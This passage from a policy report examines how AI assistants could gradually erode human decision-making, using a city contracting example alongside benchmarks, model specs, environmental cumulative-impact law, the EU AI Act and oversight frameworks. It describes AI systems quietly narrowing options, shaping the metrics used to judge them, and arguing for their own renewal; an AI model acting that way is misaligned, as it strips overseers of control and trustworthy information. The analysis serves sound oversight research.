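Otherwise it may confuse a change in the assistant with a change in the grading. Suppose the city uses software to grade the assistant's contract files. Last year's average was 70 and this year's is 80, but the supplier has updated both the assistant and the grader. Gong and colleagues propose scoring saved versions with different graders under the same conditions, and scoring successive versions with one unchanged grader. With invented numbers, the result might be:

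| | Last year's assistant | This year's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's grader | 70 | 72 |
| This year's grader | 78 | 80 |

Eight of the ten points came from the new grader, and only two came from improvement in the assistant. If the new grader had raised only the new assistant's score, the city would have reason to suspect that the grader and the assistant had adapted to each other.

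This requires an old version to test. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 2026 with 90 days' notice but did not change access for software developers. A city that cannot keep the old model cannot give it new tasks, but the city can still keep its old files and have the new grader score those.

Gong and colleagues also advise keeping the candidates that a selection process rejects. In their example, two proposed updates to an AI system would cause harmful actions at rates of 10 and 30 percent, an average of 20 percent. A process that always selects the second update raises the risk by 10 percentage points compared with picking at random. An auditor could make the same comparison for road contracts if the city kept the files of the firms the assistant passed over. Their paper sets out a framework but does not test it.

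### Testing whether models support independence

Before buying an assistant, a city might want to know whether the underlying model tends to leave decisions to people. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, using 500 invented user messages for each kind.

| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
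| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Wants the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
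| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest on avoiding value manipulation. They averaged 59.5 percent on deferring important decisions, compared with 17.8 percent for xAI's models. In that category, a typical answer expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent on social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7 percent.

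AI did most of the testing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and selected the better ones, and o3 graded the answers, including its own. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 was therefore closer to the consensus than a typical person was. Three other models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranked the assistants in much the same order, so bias toward OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain o3's ranking, though all four graders could still have overlooked the same things.

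*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a later, broader test with longer conversations. It covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. In the category "Agency & Purpose", the models showed the desired behaviour in 56.0 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 43.9 percent. In one conversation, a user was weighing two job offers and the model opened with a recommendation. The models did worse on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3 percent of conversations.

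These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, since the simulated users were pushy. Reviewers on the team judged that 71 percent of a sample put significant or extreme pressure on the model. AI models again served as both the user (Claude Sonnet 5) and the judge (GPT-5.6 Luna), and both were also among the ten models tested. In the cases that outside experts reviewed, the majority agreed with the judge 83.3 percent of the time. That is good compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, but it leaves about one verdict in six in dispute.

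Sharma and colleagues hope that such benchmarks will help people choose between assistants. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using theirs as a ranking or a training target, because a model could learn to ask a clarifying question every time without becoming more useful to someone who wants to stay in charge. The two aims are hard to combine because developers will train for any score that customers look at. For the city, the larger gap is that HumanAgencyBench covers only single replies and ImpactBench only short conversations, so neither measures what happens to a person or a register over a year.

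### Rules that developers write for their models

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Two rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bear directly on foreclosure. A model acting for a user must stay within an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and when it must stop for approval. Within that scope, it should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. A model told to clean up an inbox, for example, should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user a list before it cancels any subscriptions. It should also make backups before an irreversible step and record how to reverse what it has done.

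Too many requests for approval could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", so under the rules a good scope lets the model take trivial actions without asking.

OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The models may not pursue company revenue, or resources and survival for themselves, as goals of their own. A section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. In *our approach to the model spec*, the company says it does not intend to optimise answers for time users spend without benefit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude applies a test close to Kahn's, accepting reliance that a person would endorse on reflection.

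The city's assistant could follow OpenAI's rules on side effects closely and still empty the register, because each removal is small and within its task. Under the rules, the assistant should also prefer steps it can easily reverse over steps that would require the user to do something. Like reachability penalties, this preference doesn't guard against removals that the assistant can undo but the committee cannot.

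The agreed scope could help close this gap. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a standard form, with entries such as a maximum cost and a latest time. The city could add a limit on the number of firms removed since January. This limit would be useful only if it carried over from one task to the next, and software outside the model should do the counting.

There is only partial evidence of how well models follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that OpenAI's models complied in 72 to 89 percent of 596 test conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, which graded the conversations, also got the top score. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute figures too seriously, because the test does not weight the rules by importance or by how often they matter in practice. The test also covers only text conversations. OpenAI uses separate internal tests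 to check how its models behave as agents, where the rules on side effects matter most.

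## Safeguards in law and public oversight

A city can repeal its own limit on removals as easily as it adopted one, and most cities that buy an assistant will never adopt one. A law could require such limits everywhere. Environmental law has the longest experience with harm that builds up from small acts, such as the loss of a wetland one field at a time.

### Counting small projects together

Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Regulations from 1978 extended this requirement to "cumulative impact", the project's effects combined with those of all other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carries them out. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1508.7 Cumulative impact* (2010) covers "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place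 over a period of time". In 1982 the ecologist William Odum used Kahn's phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" to describe such damage.

A European directive from 1985 likewise requires countries to assess projects that are likely to have significant environmental effects. For some kinds of project, countries may set thresholds to decide which projects need an assessment. Ireland chose 50 hectares for peat extraction, 70 for new forests and 100 for land reclamation. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that these thresholds broke the directive, because they were based only on size and did nothing to stop developers from splitting a large project into small ones.

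The European Commission, which brought the case, gave several examples. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the limit. By the time somebody asked in 1996 whether the extraction needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 sites where people had recently cleared the rock to make pasture. The sites averaged about four hectares, against a limit of 100, and nobody had assessed any of them. Ireland replied that their total of 256 hectares was very little in an area of 30,000 hectares, but the court found that the clearances together were likely to have significant effects.

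Ireland's rule on forests is the most instructive for AI because it already used a running total, which included everything the same applicant had planted on adjacent land in the previous three years. The court pointed out that several developers could still plant side by side without an assessment if each stayed under 70 hectares. The three-year window left another gap, because a developer who planted 17 hectares a year would never have more than 68 counted but would plant 170 in ten years. A city that counted removals separately for each department, or only over the past few months, would have the same two gaps.

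Ireland also objected that the Commission had not proved that anyone was abusing the thresholds. The CJEU held that the Commission did not have to prove this, because the directive exists to prevent harm and the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules. By the same reasoning, a council could replace its five-firm rule without first proving that the assistant had deliberately avoided reviews.

The Commission also complained that intensive sheep farming had degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland, far more land than in the Burren, but this complaint failed. The court accepted that sheep farming had grown unchecked and might harm the environment, but found that the Commission had not shown that grazing was a "project". A rule about projects is hard to apply to harm that comes from many people doing a little more of something ordinary. In the version of the threat model without a goal,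 harm often builds up this way, since nobody proposes to get rid of the local firms.

### The narrowing of the American rules

Even at its strongest, NEPA required a study and left the decision to the agency. An agency can approve a project even after finding that it will drain a marsh. According to *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026), nobody has ever successfully challenged the substance of an agency's decision under the Act.

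The duty to add up effects was also easy to remove because it came more from regulations and court rulings than from the Act itself. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) repealed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) records, and restored it in 2022. CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

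In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the reviews further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had held that the responsible agency should also have studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would bring. The Supreme Court disagreed 8–0, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects outside their control, and that courts should largely defer to an agency's view of where one project ends and the next begins.

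Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, warn that this ruling could blur the line between separate projects and the unlawful splitting of one project, which American law calls "segmentation". The justices assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls call it a myth that other agencies will deal with such effects, since most federal environmental laws address one source and one pollutant at a time. Within days of the ruling, the Interior Department cited it in a study of a Montana coal mine to argue that it did not have to consider the effects of burning the coal.

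Two lesser-known changes matter more for metric capture. In 2025 the council told agencies to prioritize documents prepared by a project's own sponsor, so the party under review supplies more of the evidence. In April 2026 it told them they could rely on past studies to exempt a whole category of projects. Earlier guidance had required them to monitor finished projects and check whether those studies had predicted the effects correctly.

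### Hectares and options

A rule about AI systems could borrow much of the Irish ruling. The count of removals would start on a fixed date and cover every system and department that can remove an option. Some removals would also trigger a review whatever the total, because a small change can do serious harm, as planting trees on a small area of rare bog can. The city, for example, could review any removal that left fewer than five local firms. It started with ten, so the sixth local removal would trigger a review even if no other firm had left the register.

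However, options are harder to count than hectares. Surveyors measuring the same clearing will get nearly the same figure, but officials may disagree about whether near-identical firms count as separate options. Hectares of a bog are also worth roughly the same as one another, while the firms on a shrinking register are not. And when the assistant never drafts an option, there is no visible gap to measure.

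The timing of review also differs. Environmental agencies usually review a project before it starts, because the developer needs their consent. No one applies for consent to drop a supplier with a lapsed certificate, so review can come only after some of the losses. It is therefore important that the first losses are easy to reverse.

A practical law would count proxies for options, such as registered suppliers, decisions that went against the system's recommendation, or staff who can still do the work without the system. Each of these can become a target. For example, a city that had to keep 40 firms on its register could fill it with firms that never bid.

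### Small changes to an AI system

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and border control. A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

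This gives the rule a fixed baseline, since each change is compared with the original assessment rather than last month's version. But the provider can exempt future changes by describing them in that assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the decision about which changes to describe a strategic choice. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the series.) The effect of the exemption therefore depends on its wording. If a plan allows any update that lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates can lower it by ten points. Measuring against the original version would limit the total loss to one point.

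CERRE gives the example of a shop that uses AI to screen job applicants. The personnel department uses the supplier's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. It changes no code or training data, but different people now reach the interview. It is unclear whether changing the settings in this way counts as a substantial modification.

In another of its examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first supplier's update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, and it is exempt because it was in the supplier's plan. But the ward system was tuned to the old estimates and may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The hospital's system as a whole may therefore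 have changed substantially even though no single system in it has.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines also address changes to who supervises a system, which would help when an employer quietly cuts the number of reviewers. But even perfect guidelines would not cover the city's register, because the threat model concerns changes to users' choices, and these could occur all year without any modification to the assistant.

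### When developers reassess their models

Developers' voluntary safety frameworks have also had to account for gradual improvement in AI models. Early versions set thresholds for testing based on "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

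Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required an assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch progress from fine-tuning and better tools. In 2024 the company changed the second trigger to "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Both triggers are cumulative. Three improvements of 1.5 times each multiply to about 3.4, and a fourth brings the total to about 5.1, so the fourth would trigger an assessment even though each step was far below the limit. The baseline moved after each assessment, but this is harmless if the assessment is thorough and tests the model against a fixed standard of danger.

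Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) also lists its lapses under the first policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique, objected that the new text promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, instead of promising an assessment at least every six months.

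Neither trigger is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, the extra analysis is due within 30 days of finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models already covered.

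The baseline for requiring an extra analysis rises with each new model that has a published analysis. If "significantly more capable" meant 20 percent and each new model was 10 percent more capable than the last, no release would trigger an extra analysis, even though the fifth model would be 61 percent more capable than the starting point. The regular reports reduce this problem because they cover every publicly available model and must state the total remaining risk, so the accumulated change should appear within six months.

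One threshold in the policy can miss growing dependence on AI. Anthropic counts its AI research as automated if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. In July it clarified that steady progress does not meet the second condition, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. A laboratory could therefore come to rely on AI for most of its research without meeting that condition. The condition is reasonable for detecting runaway acceleration, but tracking whether people could still do the work would require a different measure.

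The policy also addresses metric capture. It recommends that once research is automated to this degree, developers treat much of the key safety evidence as suspect, because AI systems may have produced or manipulated it. This goes further than Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6, but it is one of a set of industry-wide recommendations that the company says it cannot promise to follow alone.

The policy has had nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, which is good practice, but anyone who wants to know how much the policy has changed since the first version has to combine the lists.

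### A person who can say no

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is going wrong, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

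These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), another law firm, gives 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety rules.

Article 14 would probably not apply to the city's assistant, since choosing road builders is not on the list of high-risk uses. Systems that only perform a preparatory task for a decision are also exempt. Drafting a shortlist can look like preparation, even though it controls the agenda by determining which options are considered. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the result, and the authorities can overrule a provider that claims it wrongly, but only if they notice the error.

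Where Article 14 does apply, critics doubt that it achieves much by itself. A reviewer needs time, knowledge and a workable alternative. The Act sets no minimum time for each case, and a reviewer who has to approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, because training in the flight experiments did not help people notice what the computer had left out. The Act also doesn't require a sensible response when a reviewer rejects a recommendation. Robodebt's recipients could formally object too, but they often lacked the records they needed.

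In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that much of the confusion comes from treating oversight and control as the same thing. Control happens before or during a system's operation and is meant to prevent failures, for example through a software limit or a person who must approve each step. Oversight takes place through governance or happens afterwards. It can detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid them next time, but it can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control.

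In the city, the committee's vote on each contract is a control, and the auditor's yearly check is oversight. The five-firm rule is what Manheim and Homewood call passive oversight, an alarm that brings in a person when it goes off. The assistant makes the removals without approval, so they are subject to no control, and the only oversight of them is the five-firm alarm, which does not go off.

All oversight requires detecting failures, and oversight after the fact also requires reversing them or at least repairing the harm. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when nothing better exists. Suppose the city's auditor examines a quarter of the removals, recognises 40 percent of the unjustified ones among them, and can bring back half of those firms. She then corrects 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5 percent, of the unjustified removals. If she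 waits until most of the dropped firms have closed and can bring back only a tenth, the figure falls to 1 percent, so auditing early can matter more than auditing carefully.

They add that oversight can stop working when people use a system in a new way. A self-driving car may rely on an adult passenger to take over in heavy rain, but there is no adult to do so once parents use the car to send their children to school alone.

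Manheim and Homewood want anyone who builds or uses a system to explain which risks a human reviewer should catch, under what conditions this works and how it could fail. They do not dismiss human review, but they argue that a person's presence alone does not show that it works. They cite Riikka Koulu's warning that such a person can become an "empty procedural shell". Their framework comes from a review of earlier work, and they have not tested whether organisations that use it catch more failures. They also accept that no known method is good enough for some systems, which leaves the option of not using them.

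### Who defines and checks the measures in the United States

American laws on advanced AI mostly let developers choose the measures used to judge their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, so it does not cover losses that build up through thousands of separate acts, however large the total.

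New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest developer covered.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further in checking developers' work. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The value of these audits will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily.

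*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

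A limit on growth would be the closest of these to a cumulative threshold, though it would apply to models' capabilities rather than the choices people still have. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could not use a weak federal rule to avoid Illinois's audits.

### Measuring whether people still decide

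Moon and Boudreaux recommend four measures that address the threat model more directly. The first is "agency evaluations", which could measure whether a system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences their choices, or filters the options they see. Existing tests examine what a model can do and whether it behaves well, but not how it changes the decisions of the people around it. Evaluators could test for filtering by using a register of 40 invented firms and recording which ones never reach the shortlist.

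They also want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Such a rule would need careful wording. If a committee of five needs four votes to act and AI systems hold two of the seats, every winning coalition includes at least two people. The committee would therefore satisfy a rule that people make up at least half of any winning coalition. But the three people could not decide anything without the vote of at least one AI system, and the two systems together could block any decision. A stricter rule would require that people be able to reach a decision on their own.

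The third recommendation is to track the make-up of decisive coalitions over many years, because individual changes may not look alarming. The last is for organisations to test reversibility before they need it.

European financial law already has something similar. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, including by taking the work back themselves, and to test that plan. The city might run such a test by switching the assistant off for two weeks and having the clerks award five contracts. It would learn how long the work took, what it cost and whom the clerks had to ask for help. This would reveal much more than a written plan, which could rely on clerks who no longer remember how to do the job.

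Moon and Boudreaux have not shown that any of these measures would slow the loss of human control. But the measures have the advantage of assessing effects on people directly, which the American laws on developers do not do.

### Authority that expires

Legislatures often give a power an expiry date, known as a sunset clause, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it. A council could delegate purchasing to an AI assistant for two years at a time. If nobody made the case for renewal, the assistant would lose that authority without anyone having to campaign to take it back.

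Experience with sunset clauses is mixed. When the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The provisions may have proved useful, or legislators may find it hard to let a power lapse once an agency depends on it.

An expiry date can also strengthen the assistant's position. If the clerks can no longer award contracts, nobody will repair the roads once the assistant's authority lapses. The council would then be in the same position as the voters with the bad old bridge, with a deadline adding to the pressure. The council could avoid this by holding the reversibility test six months before expiry, while there is still time to hire, and by allowing one short extension on the old terms. It should also have someone other than the assistant write the case for renewal.

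### Gaps, costs and captured auditors

Each instrument helps with some channels and leaves others open.

| Instrument | Foreclosure | Agenda control | Metric capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative-effects review | Adds up losses across acts and departments | Misses options that nobody drafted | Weak if the reviewed party supplies the figures |
| Substantial modification | Covers changes to the system only | May cover a new way of ranking | Provider lists the exempt changes |
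| Developers' reassessments | Little effect on users' options | Little effect | Can examine whether AI shaped the safety evidence |
| Article 14 | Reviewer can reverse outputs she knows about | Little help with missing options | Depends on where she gets her information |
| State laws on developers | Outside their scope | Outside their scope | Developer writes the framework; Illinois adds auditors |
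| Agency evaluations and coalition counts | Track who can still decide | Could test for omitted options | Add measures the system did not write |
| Reversibility tests | Find options that exist only on paper | Show whether staff know other options | Provide results produced without the system |
| Expiry dates | Reopen the decision to delegate | Weak if the system drafts the renewal | Weak if its own figures support renewal |

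All of these safeguards take time and money, though some take much less than others. If a review takes 40 hours of staff time, reviewing each of the city's 24 removals would take 960 hours, while one review after every ten removals would take 80. Ireland reasonably argued that assessing every small turf-cutter would cost more than the turf was worth. A cumulative rule can avoid this problem by assessing the bog as a whole instead of each turf-cutter.

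Opponents of a decision can also use reviews to delay it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made this complaint in the railway case, and Kranz and Perls acknowledge that developers of environmentally useful projects share it. But Kranz and Perls also cite research that found long delays under NEPA are rare and often come from short-staffed agencies and overlapping standards. If a law requires reviews but does not fund reviewers, it will cause delays, and people will then call for its repeal.

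Auditors can also come to serve the interests of the companies they review. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports may have no financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. These rules are sensible, but the company selects the reviewers itself, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose its board. A full outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar.

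*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment on how to keep auditors honest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

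Illinois, or a group of cities that use the same assistant, could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second auditor could put her own instrument in the chimney. An auditor of AI systems may have to read thousands of files and will probably use AI to do it, so the second auditor should use a different model from the first.
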